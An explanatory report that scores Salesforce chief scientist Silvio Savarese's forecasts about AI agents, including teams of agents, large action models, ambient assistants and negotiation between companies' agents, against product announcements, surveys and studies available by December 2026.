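# Silvio Savarese's predictions about the evolution of AI agents

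## Who is Silvio Savarese, and what has he predicted about AI agents?

Silvio Savarese is a computer scientist who runs the research laboratory of Salesforce, an American company that sells businesses software for tracking customers, sales and service requests. Since 2023 he has published forecasts about AI agents. These are programs that use a language model to take actions towards a goal, such as changing a record or placing an order, as well as to write text. He expects single agents to give way to teams of agents inside a company, and those teams then to deal with other companies' agents.

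Savarese spent most of his career in universities. According to *Silvio Savarese*, a profile on Salesforce's site, he earned a doctorate in electrical engineering at Caltech in 2005, taught at the University of Michigan and became a tenured associate professor at Stanford. He joined Salesforce in 2021 after nearly 11 years at Stanford working on robotics, machine learning and language models, according to the notes to a podcast interview, *Silvio Savarese, EVP Salesforce, From Ivory Tower to Corporate Labs* (2024). He is now the company's executive vice president and chief scientist, keeps an adjunct post at Stanford and sits on the United Nations' scientific panel on AI.

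His forecasts refer to AI assistants, agents and orchestrator agents. Suppose a customer writes to a shop to exchange a pair of boots for the next size up. An AI assistant, which vendors often call a copilot, helps one person, mostly on request, such as by drafting a reply when the service clerk asks for one. An agent carries out the exchange by finding the order, reserving the larger pair and booking the courier. An orchestrator agent gives the stock question to one specialised agent and the delivery to another, then combines their results into a single answer.

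Savarese distinguishes assistants from agents slightly differently. In Salesforce's *The Rise of Large Action Models Heralds the Next Wave*, he wrote that both can act, sometimes entirely on their own, but they differ in whom they serve. An assistant learns one user's habits and keeps them private. Agents are "built to be shared (and scaled)", and they learn how a team works and pass on what they learn to each other.

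### The forecasts and their dates

Several of the essays are undated, so their dates have to be inferred from other sources. The first, Salesforce's *Toward Actionable Generative AI*, introduced the term large action model, or LAM, for a language model that can carry out tasks by using other software. It probably appeared by mid-August 2023, because an interview with Savarese that Salesforce (2023) published on 16 August links to it. However, Salesforce edited the interview a year later and may have added the link then, and one blog post from early 2024, Little Miss Data's *Large Action Models*, dates the essay to "late 2023". The year seems safe, since Morrison's *Large action models and the promise of true agency* also gives 2023. It dates the essay on assistants and agents to September 2024.

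Salesforce's *Beyond the AI Hype* (2026), the article on five trends, probably first appeared in December 2025. It begins with 2025 drawing to a close, and the reprint published on Salesforce's Asia-Pacific site on 11 February 2026 uses an illustration stored in a folder for December 2025. The latest item in the record is a March 2026 briefing, reported in CIO's *Salesforce AI Research identifies trends shaping agentic AI* (2026).

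| Date | Forecast | Stated deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, probably by mid-August | Large action models may make it possible to automate entire processes. Later they could work in teams, with one model coordinating the rest. | None beyond "soon" and "the years ahead" |
| September 2024 | AI that acts on its own in business will take two main forms: assistants that adapt to one person and agents that a whole team shares. | None beyond "a near future" |
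| Late 2024 | Agents will work in "swarms". This was his entry in Salesforce's annual predictions. | 2025 |
| 7 January 2025 | Business agents will pass through three stages, from specialised single agents to agents that deal across companies. | None |
| 2025 | Business AI should aim at Enterprise General Intelligence (EGI), meaning high capability together with high consistency. | He attached one later: 18 months, in the five-trends article, for buyers to adopt matching criteria |
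| Probably December 2025 | Five trends: AI that helps in the background without a prompt; a shared language for agents of different companies; training in simulated workplaces; EGI; and AI that understands physical space. | 12 to 18 months for most of it |
| 26 March 2026 | Three trends in agentic AI, which his laboratory presented together with AI Foundry, an initiative to help companies build whole AI systems instead of relying on single models. | Through 2027 |

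Savarese had most of his main ideas at the start. In the 2023 essay he imagined several LAMs working together under a "chief of staff" that reports to a human, and a car dealer's LAM answering enquiries from customers' LAMs. In the August interview he called the coordinating model a "director". Over the next three years he added detail and, towards the end, deadlines.

Savarese's vocabulary changed more than his ideas did. In 2023 he used "LAM" for the agent itself ("I've come to call these agents Large-Action Models"), but by September 2024 the term meant the models that power agents. Meanwhile, a different company, Rabbit, had spread the term by using it to promote a handheld device in January 2024. At the end of 2025 Savarese described orchestrator agents as acting like personal AI assistants, although a year earlier he had used "assistant" for a separate category. Anyone checking his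 forecasts therefore has to go by his descriptions rather than his terms.

### Three stages without a timetable

Salesforce's January 2025 essay *The Agentic AI Era* is the fullest statement of where Savarese thinks agents are going. He took the names of the stages it describes from music.

- **"Monophonic"**: a single specialised agent does one defined kind of task, such as watching stock levels or summarising a customer's bills.
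- **"Polyphonic"**: several specialised agents within the same company work towards a common goal, and an orchestrator agent coordinates them. His example is a shop exchange much like the boots above. The orchestrator assembles the answer, and a human employee reviews it before the customer sees it.
- **"Ensemble"**: agents deal with each other across company boundaries. A customer's own agent might bargain with a car rental firm's agent, each trying to get the better of the deal.

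He gave no dates for any of them. The closest he came was writing that the era was beginning "now" and that businesses were only at the start of it. His January 2025 prediction was therefore about the order of events. Delays would not prove it wrong, but it would be wrong if dealings between companies became common while companies were still running their own agents one at a time.

Savarese also defined the last stage somewhat loosely. In the introduction to his essay he summarised it as "enterprise-level orchestration", which sounds like a large system inside one company. In the body he defined it by agents crossing organisational boundaries, which is much harder to achieve. He has kept to the second definition since, and it is the one worth testing.

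In the five-trends article, he did give a timeframe. He wrote that some of what he described existed as prototypes and that most of it would "become enterprise reality within 12-18 months". Counting from December 2025, that means between December 2026 and about the middle of 2027. The February reprint repeats the phrase unchanged, and counting from then moves both dates two months later. As of early December 2026, no prediction with only this general deadline is overdue. Some predictions have an earlier deadline. For example, he expected agents that listen to sales conversations and make suggestions unprompted to be "in the market in the coming year", which means by about the end of 2026.

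### His words and his colleagues'

Salesforce also publishes a yearly collection of short predictions from several executives, and the others' predictions are easy to misattribute to Savarese. In the 2025 edition, Savarese's entry was about swarms. Adam Evans, who heads the company's AI business, predicted that copilots would become a commodity, meaning that every vendor would have one and none could stand out by offering it. Mick Costigan, of the company's forecasting group, Salesforce Futures, predicted teams of agents. In a separate article, Salesforce Futures went further, declaring that "2025 will be the year multi-agent systems take center stage". Nothing in Savarese's January essay is as bold, and the essay doesn't mention a year.

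The next edition, Salesforce's *The Future of AI Agents* (2025), came out on 25 November 2025 and replaced the earlier one at the same web address, so old links to the swarms forecast now lead to different predictions. The new edition quotes 26 executives, but not Savarese. Muralidhar Krishnaprasad, a technology chief at the company, has an entry under the heading that the multi-agent enterprise "will finally arrive" in 2026. If "finally" is an admission that this didn't happen in 2025, it applies more to Costigan's group than to Savarese.

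Some of Savarese's colleagues were more cautious on the same subjects. Peter Schwartz, who heads strategic planning, wrote in that edition that ambient intelligence, AI that works in the background, was getting "closer to reality", and warned that predictions about new interfaces are "notoriously difficult". About a month later, Savarese predicted that this kind of product would be on the market within a year. Marc Escobosa of Salesforce Futures predicted that agents would practise in simulated workplaces by 2026, but thought that tools for office workers to run their own simulations would probably come later.

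The separation can't be perfect. Savarese thanked Schwartz and the Futures team for their contributions to the writing of the 2023 essay, and four other people for insights and contributions to the five trends. His laboratory produced the March 2026 trends collectively, and Savarese was the person CIO quoted. Still, he chose to put his own name on the essays, so they are the fairest basis for judging him.

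### Why the forecasts are hard to score

The predictions are hard to check partly because of their wording. A forecast that "we will begin to see" teams of agents comes true if one company runs one pilot project, however many projects fail elsewhere. The five-trends article makes several forecasts like this, including that new benchmarks "will emerge". The 12-to-18-month forecast is also vague, because "most" allows some of the predictions to fail without identifying which, and "enterprise reality" could mean anything from a product on a price list to one that most large firms use every day.

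Some of Savarese's predictions are specific enough to be proved wrong. He predicted that within 18 months measures of consistency and capability would be "literal line items in every RFP", the document a company uses to invite suppliers to bid. He also predicted that proof of training in simulation would become as standard in buying AI as security audits. Taken literally, the first prediction will almost certainly fail, because it covers every RFP. A reasonable test for his vaguer predictions is how a business planning its budget would have understood them, which is that ordinary companies, not just Salesforce and its pilot customers, would be using the technology by the predicted date.

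The other difficulty is that Savarese works for a company that sells what he predicts. He has never hidden this. In the 2023 interview he described his team as "solving critical pain points that support Salesforce's business needs". But his forecasts have become more closely tied to Salesforce's products over time. He opened the January 2025 essay with the launch of Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building and running agents, and called it a pivotal moment. At the end of that year he wrote that Agentforce was "already demonstrating" the polyphonic stage inside companies, using his employer's product as evidence that his own forecast had been fulfilled. His forecast about simulation raises the same problem. Salesforce had already built a simulation environment, eVerse, when he predicted that buyers would insist on simulated training. Buyers who believed him and wrote the requirement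 into their tenders would both help Salesforce and make the forecast come true.

Salesforce has also added marketing to Savarese's older texts. It now publishes his 2023 essay under a new title, *What Are Large Action Models (LAMs)?*, with an invitation between paragraphs to calculate the savings from Agentforce. Product names don't show whether the software has improved, either. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce renames AIForce to SIForce after Trump’s push*, reported that Salesforce renamed an agent platform in October 2026 to follow the president's preference for the term "super intelligence".

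There are also good reasons to take Savarese's predictions seriously. As the head of a research laboratory, he sees prototypes long before the public does and can tell which problems his staff are close to solving. He was writing about software that acts, and about teams of such software, in 2023, before Agentforce existed and before Rabbit popularized the term LAM. In July 2024 his laboratory released two small models of the kind he had described, xLAM-1B and xLAM-7B. He also acknowledged weaknesses, warning in the first essay that it was "still not a given" that LAMs could be trusted to behave predictably. In the 2024 essay he listed memory, false statements and the lack of rules for how agents should talk to each other as unsolved problems.

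His laboratory also publishes results that are awkward for Salesforce's sales message, which suggests that its research is not only promotion. One of its papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, reported that automatically assembled teams of agents cost more to run than single agents and did no better (Salesforce, 2026). *When Agents Meet*, a post of 4 December that Savarese co-wrote, reported weaknesses in agents that negotiate (Venkit, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

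Laboratory work is good evidence about what engineers will be able to build, but much weaker evidence about how quickly thousands of companies will buy it, reorganize their work around it and trust it with customers. Several of the firmest deadlines in the five-trends article are about this kind of adoption. Savarese does hear from Salesforce's customers, but he describes them as those "ready to deploy AI where the stakes—and the learning—are highest", and they are likely to adopt agents sooner than other companies.

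## Have companies moved from single assistants to teams of agents?

In his 2024 essay for Salesforce, Savarese imagined a personal assistant for a salesperson with a month of back-to-back meetings. The assistant would follow each meeting, note what matters and answer questions about it later. It would call a single action for a small job, such as looking up a help article, and delegate larger jobs to agents shared by the whole organisation. He expected that when one of these shared agents improved, "every other agent of that type should make the same gains, immediately". He also predicted that agents would begin working in "swarms" in 2025.

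Assistants now pass work to business software, although many come from companies other than Salesforce. In August 2026, Salesforce announced Claudeforce, a partnership with the AI company Anthropic (Salesforce, 2026). Its first product lets a seller work on live Salesforce records from inside Claude, Anthropic's assistant, using 37 prebuilt sales skills. *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Salesforce launched ChatGPTforce, a similar plugin for OpenAI's ChatGPT, on 2 December, after an earlier one for Microsoft's Copilot. A prebuilt skill is closer to what Savarese called an action than to a shared agent with its own job. ChatGPTforce will also connect to OpenAI's autonomous agents, which is closer to the delegation he had in mind.

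### How a team would handle an exchange

In his January 2025 essay for Salesforce, Savarese described a size exchange in which a different agent handled each part, with a human at the end.

1. A front-line service agent takes in the request.
2. An inventory agent checks which locations still have the right size.
3. A logistics agent works out the shipping options and how long each would take.
4. A billing agent reviews the customer's account history and payment options.
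5. An orchestrator agent combines the results into one reply that suits the company's style.
6. A human employee reviews the draft, refines it and shares it with the customer.

Only some of these steps can run at the same time. The billing agent can start immediately, but the logistics agent can't estimate a delivery time until the inventory agent has found the product.

Companies have already moved away from the last step. In the second edition of its Agentic Enterprise Index, published in August, Salesforce (2026) reports that AI agents in customer service at companies running Agentforce resolved about seven chats in ten without human help and passed 32% to staff. In most of these conversations, no employee approves a draft before the customer sees it, and people take over only when the agent gets stuck. On this point, Savarese's example was more cautious than his employer's customers have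 been.

### Do teams do better than one agent?

Savarese gave three main reasons for preferring teams. Agents with narrower jobs would make up fewer answers, a company could confine sensitive data to particular agents, and it could keep adding specialized agents as its needs changed.

Google researchers provided the best evidence on the first reason in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). They compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In a centralised team, one agent coordinates the others, as in Savarese's example. Agents in a decentralised team communicate directly with each other, while those in an independent team work separately and only their results are combined. A hybrid team has a coordinator, but its members can also communicate directly.

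The results depended heavily on the task. Teams did up to 80.8% better than a single agent on financial reasoning, where the work could be split into separate parts. They did as much as 70% worse on planning tasks in which each step depended on the one before. These are relative changes, so if a single agent had scored 40 out of 100 on both tasks, the best team result would be about 72 and the worst 12.

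The researchers also found that teams without a central check tended to spread errors more than teams with one. This supports Savarese's design, which has both an orchestrator and a human reviewer. Two other findings are less encouraging for it. Coordination helped less once a single agent was already good at the task, and single agents have improved a great deal since he wrote. Teams also seemed to have extra overhead on tasks needing many tools, and an exchange requires look-ups in stock, delivery and payment systems. His own laboratory also got disappointing results with automatically assembled teams.

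These results don't directly test his claim about invented answers, since an agent can fail a benchmark task for many other reasons. They do show that dividing work among agents doesn't reliably improve performance. A company would need to try its own task with both a single agent and a team before paying for a team.

The argument about sensitive data concerns security design, so benchmark scores have little bearing on it. The argument has some merit, because a malicious message can't trick the front-line agent into looking up payment details that only the billing agent can read. But this protection comes from limits on access, which a company can also put on a single agent. Salesforce announced a product for this, Agent Identity, on 3 December 2026. It can let an agent read account details and draft an email but not send it, according to Dotson (2026) in *Salesforce gives AI agents identities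 of their own and a collective memory*. A team also has its own weak point, the orchestrator, which sees results from every specialist.

Savarese was right that adding agents would be easy. Salesforce reports on the Index's official page that companies take 1.9 days on average to create one, 53% less than in February 2025. Getting the agents to work together is harder. Desiree Motamedi, a Salesforce marketing executive, told Dotson that employees and whole departments were building agents on different platforms, with different levels of access to company information. Salesforce also sells a product for this problem, MuleSoft Agent Fabric, which it promotes as the "missing foundation" that lets agents cooperate "instead of operating in silos". This sales pitch makes sense only if many customers' agents work in isolation.

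### What companies are running

The average company in the Index had nearly three times as many active agents in April 2026 as in February 2025, rising from five to 13 according to Enterprise DNA. Those agents could be working together or doing unconnected jobs. The Index has no figure for how many of them pass work to each other.

The engineering company Siemens uses a team of two agents to handle sales enquiries. It has 18,000 sellers and receives 2,800 unqualified enquiries a week. One agent contacts the potential customer and keeps the conversation going. The other collects missing information, applies the company's rules for judging whether the enquiry is worth pursuing and sends it to the right seller. The agents coordinate across seven business units within one company, but two agents are far too few to be a swarm.

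Meanwhile, single agents have taken on a wider range of work. The average agent could use two skills at the start of 2025 and six by the end of it, and retailers' agents reached nine during the holiday season. The share of agents' work outside their main area rose from 1.3% in February 2025 to 5.9% in April 2026. The share is still small, but its growth is not what one would expect from Savarese's argument for specialists. A service agent that can check stock, arrange a courier and issue a refund could handle the exchange alone.

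The Index also leaves out companies that tried agents and gave up or paused, because it includes only those with agents running in every month from February 2025 to April 2026. Forkast called this a "survivorship filter". The trade press article *Salesforce Says Agentforce Adoption Is Accelerating* (Willing, 2026) warned that poor data, complicated workflows and unclear measures of success could keep wider use from improving customers' experience.

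Salesforce also reports rapid growth in Agentforce revenue, but it keeps changing what it counts. In August, Salesforce (2026) reported that annual recurring revenue from Agentforce, meaning subscription income at a yearly rate, had passed $1.5 billion, up more than 240% in a year. From that quarter, the figure also includes the company's other AI offerings, its Slackbot assistant and Headless 360, a product that opens Salesforce's systems to outside agents. Even with these additions, the figure equals only about 3% of the revenue Salesforce expects for the full year.

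Salesforce's task counts don't show whether agents worked in teams or alone. The company counted 7.2 billion tasks by its AI agents and features in the quarter that ended in October, compared with 4 billion in an earlier period under a restated measure, according to EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026). Salesforce had originally reported 3.2 billion for the previous quarter. If that is the earlier period, the new counting method alone raised its total by 25%.

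Surveys cover companies beyond Agentforce's customers, but they mostly measure plans. Salesforce's *AI Adoption Skyrockets 282% as CIOs Enter the Era of Scale* reports that, among 200 chief information officers surveyed, the share reporting full implementation of AI of any kind, not only agents, rose from 11% to 42% in a year. It also reports that 96% said their company already used agents or planned to within two years, a figure that combines current use with plans.

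Futurum's *Salesforce’s Agentic Enterprise Index* is a more independent source, although Futurum is an analyst firm that also works for technology vendors. Of the 833 companies it surveyed, 43% expected to receive generative AI mainly through autonomous agents and 31% through copilots, so many buyers still expect to use assistants. In a separate survey of 820 organisations, 55% named reliability and invented answers as their top challenge. Futurum also estimates that Salesforce has 0.6% of the market for AI platforms, against Microsoft's 12.4%, so Agentforce's figures describe a small part of business AI.

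### Small models for taking action

Savarese also predicted that large action models would run these agents. Engineers build a large action model by training an ordinary language model further, so that a request produces a command, such as an instruction to open an app or run a program. Shelby Heinecke, a research manager in Savarese's laboratory, explained this process in SiliconANGLE's *Salesforce releases AI ‘large action models’ to power autonomous agents* (2024). Few public collections of such commands existed at the time, so her team generated artificial examples to train on.

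The resulting family, xLAM, came in four sizes. The smallest has one billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and can run on a phone. Salesforce reported that this model beat OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and a version of Claude on tool use and reasoning. The company also announced xGen-Sales, its own model for sales work in Agentforce.

The case for small models was largely that they cost less to run. An agent that handles password resets does the same narrow job repeatedly, and a small model uses less computing power and energy each time. In Computer Weekly's *Salesforce shifts focus from AI models to agentic AI*, Savarese said that small models could match big ones "as long as the use case is well specified". He thought larger models would still be useful where an orchestrator had to coordinate many agents.

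Two developments have weakened this case. Savarese told Computer Weekly that ordinary language models "are not trained to perform actions", but by 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were training their general models to use tools. His condition that the job be well specified has also become harder to meet as companies give each agent more skills.

Salesforce's deals in 2026 give mixed evidence for Savarese's predictions. In Claudeforce, Salesforce supplies the data, workflows and rules, and Claude, a general model, does the reasoning. Claude therefore decides what to do and issues the command, which is much of what Savarese had expected a LAM to do. The deal to buy Fin, a customer service company, supports him more. Fin's agent runs on Apex, a model built for customer support, and when Salesforce (2026) announced the $3.6 billion deal, it said the agent resolved more queries than leading general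 models could. The comparison needs some caution because Salesforce was praising something it had just agreed to buy. If the comparison holds, Savarese was right that a specialised model can outperform general models at a narrow job. But Apex came from another company, so its success isn't evidence that xLAM runs many agents.

### AI that works without a prompt

Ambient intelligence was the forecast with the nearest deadline, about the end of 2026. In an interview with Forward Future, Savarese described an agent that listens to a sales conversation, brings up facts about the customer, suggests answers and points out opportunities the salesperson has missed. Part of the method is to work in the background on questions the user may ask later, as OpenAI's Pulse feature does.

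Slackbot, an assistant in Salesforce's messaging service Slack, shows only part of this. Salesforce reports that 83% of its own staff use it regularly and that it saves the average employee up to five hours a week. The tasks Salesforce lists are summarising missed threads, drafting text and assembling briefs, which are mostly things people ask for. Sellers also have to ask when they use ChatGPTforce by voice.

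Other products come closer to working unprompted. In September, Rijo (2026) reported in *Salesforce agents gain a runtime that pursues goals over weeks, not chats* that Salesforce had introduced software for agents with long-running goals, along with seven prebuilt agents for sales, service, commerce and back-office work. Six were generally available, and the seventh, Hunter, which looks for new customers, was to stay in a pilot until November. An agent that pursues a goal for weeks is working in the background, even if a person set the goal.

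Companies also sell software that listens to conversations. In November 2026 Salesforce agreed to pay $2.7 billion for Cresta, whose products follow customer calls and prompt the human representative in real time. Cresta was already selling such software before Savarese made his forecast. His deadline was therefore easy to meet for call centres but harder for the ordinary sales meetings he had in mind, where a prompt has to be useful enough to justify interrupting someone in front of a customer.

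### Shared memory

Savarese predicted in 2024 that agents would spread information throughout their organisation, and that an improvement in one agent would reach all others of its type. Salesforce has made more progress on the first prediction. By December 2025 it was describing Data 360, its system for combining a company's data, as "the memory" that gave every agent the same current view of a customer. But that information came from the company's existing systems, not from what agents had learned in their work.

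Agent Memory, which Salesforce announced with Agent Identity on 3 December 2026, is meant to fill that gap by storing new information from conversations among agents, employees and customers. In Dotson's example, a customer tells a sales agent about plans to expand into Europe, and a marketing agent could then use that information to plan a campaign. This matches what Savarese wrote about spreading information, and the sharing extends to agents of different types.

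Knowing a customer's plans doesn't make an agent better at selling. Savarese predicted that agents would share skills too, so that if one service agent found a better way to settle billing disputes, all of them would use it from then on. Agents could perhaps do some of this by storing methods as well as facts. They would also need to check that a method was better before sharing it, because a bad method would spread just as quickly.

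### Verdicts as of December 2026

| Forecast | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Personal assistants will delegate to shared agents (2024) | Partly right. Delegation is common enough to be a product, but it often runs from another company's assistant to a ready-made skill. |
| What one agent learns will reach every agent of its type at once (2024) | Not yet. Salesforce has announced shared facts, but not shared improvement. |
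| Agents will begin working in swarms (2025) | Right only if "begin" covers small teams at a few companies. |
| Orchestrated teams will follow single agents inside companies (January 2025, no deadline) | Under way, but unproven as the normal arrangement. Companies have more agents, and each agent also does more by itself. |
| Small action models will power agents (2024) | Mostly wrong so far about xLAM, on the public evidence. The broader idea of specialised models has better support. |
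| Agents that listen to sales conversations and help unprompted will be on the market by about the end of 2026 | Right for call centres, where such products already existed. Unproven for ordinary sales meetings. |

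## Do agents from different companies now negotiate with each other?

On the evidence available in December 2026, agents from different companies do not negotiate with each other as a normal part of business. They have a common way to exchange messages, and some consumer agents can shop for their owners, but the clearest cases of two agents bargaining are experiments. Savarese predicted such bargaining as the last of his three stages, and since 2023 he has repeatedly used the example of getting a car to explain it.

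### The car examples

In his 2023 essay for Salesforce, Savarese described a car-buying agent that he expected in the near future. The buyer asks for a roomy, dark-coloured sedan, no older than 2014 and costing no more than $28,000. The agent searches car sites, reads reviews and rules out a model year with a reputation for faulty transmissions. It then emails or texts private sellers and local dealers, might tell the buyer's bank to draft a loan, and asks the buyer for final approval. Only the buyer has an agent in this version. A later part of the essay, about "the years ahead", describes a dealer's agent that would answer buyers' agents and also deal with manufacturers' agents.

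In a January 2025 essay for Salesforce, Savarese described a car rental in which the customer's agent tries to get the best value while the rental firm's agent tries to sell extras. If the firm's agent pushes too hard, the firm may lose the customer to a competitor. He wrote that such agents would need to negotiate well, check each other's claims and settle disputes, but he didn't say when they would be able to.

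In the five-trends article for Salesforce at the end of 2025, he added more parties to the negotiation. The buyer's agent bargains with the dealership while also making arrangements with the agents of lenders, insurers and service providers. This is much harder because the terms can depend on each other. For instance, a dealer might cut the price only if the buyer takes its loan.

The predicted timing also became firmer. *The A2A Semantic Layer*, a 2025 essay from his laboratory at Salesforce, predicted negotiation between organisations "in the next couple of years". In the five-trends article, Savarese described the shared language needed for this negotiation as new for 2026. According to CIO, he told reporters in March 2026 that personal agents would "soon" be dealing with business agents.

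Savarese returned to the car example in his 4 December 2026 post with Venkit and colleagues. In it, an assistant contacts three dealerships about a sedan under $35,000 and returns with a recommendation for a different car. The post sets this scene in "the near future", so Savarese evidently doesn't think it has arrived. Some people in the car trade expect a longer wait. Yossi Levi, founder of Car Dealership Guy, predicted that agents would negotiate car purchases with each other by 2029, according to Cerca News' *AI Agents Could Begin Negotiating Car Purchases With Each Other* (2026).

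### What Savarese said had to exist first

In January 2025, Savarese wrote that agents would need rules accepted around the world, like the ones banks use to transfer money. Without such rules, he expected agents to send each other "spam" at best and commit fraud at worst.

In April 2025, Google launched the Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, one candidate for a common format for messages between agents. If a shopper's agent is returning a pair of boots, A2A lets it find the shop's agent, send it a request it can read and receive an answer, even if the two companies built their agents on different models. But A2A doesn't settle what the agents should do if they disagree about the refund. Savarese's laboratory acknowledged in its essay on the semantic layer that A2A lets agents exchange messages but doesn't solve negotiation, verification or trust.

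Before exchanging anything, agents can read each other's Agent Cards, which Salesforce compares to résumés. *The New AI Trust Architecture*, a 2026 post by Salesforce's chief scientist and chief legal officer, describes a card that covers an agent's capabilities, its limitations, its compliance with regulations and its authority to make commitments for its owner. The card in Google's first version of A2A gave the agent's name, web address, skills and login requirements, but had no standard entry for authority. A shopper's agent could learn from that card that the shop's agent handled returns, but not whether it was allowed to waive a fee.

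Savarese claimed in the five-trends article that Google had "recently adopted" the Agent Card idea from Salesforce. Salesforce repeated this in the 2026 post, but its essay on the semantic layer describes joint development instead, with Salesforce pioneering the idea "in partnership with" Google's work on A2A. The timing fits either account, since Salesforce was one of Google's launch partners and the cards were part of A2A from the start. Salesforce's claim to have had the idea first is plausible but unproven, because all three statements come from the company itself, which benefits from the credit.

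The semantic layer is what Savarese wants to build on top of A2A. It would have six parts:

- A method for weighing several terms at once, so that a hotel guest's agent could accept a higher price in return for free cancellation.
- Shared definitions, so that "firm price" doesn't mean a final price to one agent and an opening bid to the other.
- Digital credentials that prove an agent's claims, such as compliance with health privacy law.
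- Safeguards that catch pressure tactics and legal breaches during the negotiation.
- Records of the concessions and alternatives that the agents considered.
- A way for both agents to recognise that they are stuck and put the two sides' positions to people together.

By 2026, negotiation between agents from different companies was still mostly a plan. In March, Savarese described the semantic level as the next step, and in the post with the chief legal officer he wrote that the governance standards "have not been written". Other researchers were also still working on basic rules. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes a structure for taking turns to make offers over A2A and MCP, a related protocol that connects agents to tools and data. The structure draws on 1998 work on automated negotiation. The proposal suggests that A2A did not already include a widely used structure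 of this kind.

His warning about spam has some support. Salesforce researchers studied 3.5 million comments by 78,000 agents on an agent-only social platform and found that 65% added nothing to the posts they answered. These agents were chatting rather than trading, so the study provides little evidence about fraud or how a shop's agent would behave.

### Buying from a website is different from bargaining

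Savarese predicted that agents would bargain with each other, but most of the commercial progress has been in shopping. An agent that buys from a shop's website accepts the listed price. It only has to find the product, pay and arrange delivery, as a person could by clicking. Agents that bargain have to get each other to change terms, and each has to know what terms its owner will accept.

In October 2025, Salesforce announced that it would support the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a standard for buying through AI assistants, in collaboration with the payments company Stripe. It has since released three shopping agents, named Shopper, Buyer and Merchant, which can check stock and confirm delivery dates, according to Loyalty360's *Agentic Commerce Is Here*. Choudary (2026), in *Agents*, described two new consumer agents, Muse and Instinct, as able to search, evaluate and "eventually transact".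 He also distinguished between agents that give people a single point of access to existing offers and agents that deal directly with the other side's agents on people's behalf.

Salesforce's sales figures don't distinguish sales that agents negotiated with each other from sales that agents influenced in other ways. In November 2025, Salesforce predicted that AI agents would influence $73 billion of sales in Cyber Week, the shopping period around Black Friday. That was about 22% of the $336.6 billion in total sales it later reported for the week. But an agent can influence a sale just by recommending a product that a person then buys. In July 2026, the company reported that searches through AI agents had grown by 200%, but this measures where shopping starts, not who completes the sale. The share of sales that agents negotiated with each other would be a much better test of Savarese's forecast.

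There is more evidence of bargaining in purchasing departments. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reported in July that agents were already negotiating supplier contracts and closing deals, and that companies had to decide how much authority to give them. But the supplier may be represented by a human salesperson, so these deals don't necessarily involve two agents.

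AI developers were still working out how their agents should behave in negotiations. In October 2026, Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers serve a client while keeping the outcome fair, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays the Financial Times. Anthropic was also considering how often an agent should check with its owner and how suspicious it should be of the other agent, and had explored having owners sign a document setting out the agent's task and rules. Savarese's list of requirements includes two of these problems, authority and escalation.

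### What happens when two agents bargain

Agents can close deals. In December 2025, Anthropic gave 69 of its employees $100 each and had Claude agents buy and sell their belongings, with no human involvement once trading began. *Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including the purchase of a snowboard like one the buyer already owned. The employees then exchanged the goods.

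The quality of the model mattered more than the instructions. Anthropic ran the market four times, and in two runs it gave some people its strongest model of the time, Opus 4.5, and others its smallest, Haiku 4.5. Across the runs, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. One broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was. Telling an agent to negotiate aggressively made no statistically significant difference. People with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice and rated their deals as just as fair. Of the 28 people who had a different model in each mixed run, 11 preferred their Haiku results.

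Agents can also reach a deal without negotiating well. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), 160 pairs of agents negotiated over several issues, and 96.2% of them reached a deal. Only 0.7% of the deals were efficient, meaning that no change could have helped one side without hurting the other, and the average deal wasted 20.5% of the value available to the two sides together. Both sides wanted the same outcome on one issue, but 76.6% of the deals didn't include it. Picking at random from the packages that both sides would have accepted would have wasted only 3.7 percentage points more on average. Honest agents wasted nearly as much as agents that could be strategic about what they disclosed.

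### Savarese's car negotiations

The December 2026 post summarises a study of this problem that Savarese co-wrote. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had a buyer's agent and a seller's agent negotiate ten terms of a car sale: price, delivery date, down payment, trade-in value, model, colour, interior, warranty, servicing and accessories. They gave each agent random priorities and scored its deals from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (its ideal deal). They ran 100 negotiations in each of four set-ups, giving a ranked list of the other side's priorities to neither agent, only the buyer's, only the seller's, or both.

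The post reports that informed agents identified the other side's priorities with over 70% accuracy. "Informed" means that the researchers had put the list in the agent's instructions, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. Agents without a list did less well, but still better than chance.

The agents failed to use the information. When only the seller had the list, its average score fell from 0.446 to 0.402, while the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719. Sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted without asking for enough in return. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who conceded on the model or interior didn't make up for it on price, which differed by less than $1,000 on average. The final price depended much more on the first price either side named than on how much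 the agents cared about price.

The researchers then had both agents write down, before each offer, what they would give and what they wanted in return. This didn't make the deals more efficient. In one negotiation, the buyer offered a 15% down payment for a $7,000 trade-in. The seller replied by offering accessories if the trade-in went back to $5,000. Each offer made sense alone, but the two trades moved the trade-in value in opposite directions.

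The figure for failed deals is the weakest part of the post. When sellers had the buyer's priorities, failures rose from 13% to 22% with one model, Qwen3-235B, but went from 11% to 10% with another, DeepSeek-R1. When the researchers reran the Qwen negotiations without any lists for their second experiment, only 5% failed, so the rate can move by eight points with no change in what the agents are told. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as 13% to 22% about one time in eleven. The buyer's gain is much more reliable, because it was almost the same in both models (0.069 and 0.070).

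There are two objections to the broader finding. First, the instructions told agents that making a deal was important and that any deal above their minimum was better than none, which may have encouraged sellers to give in. But informed agents were also explicitly advised to use the other side's priorities as leverage, and they mostly failed to do so. Second, both models date from 2025, and stronger models may bargain better. Anthropic's results make this likely, but other evidence suggests that the problem isn't confined to Savarese's two models. Liu, Gu and Song's *AgenticPay* (2026), a set of over 110 bargaining tasks, also revealed weak planning over long negotiations and differences between buyers and sellers.

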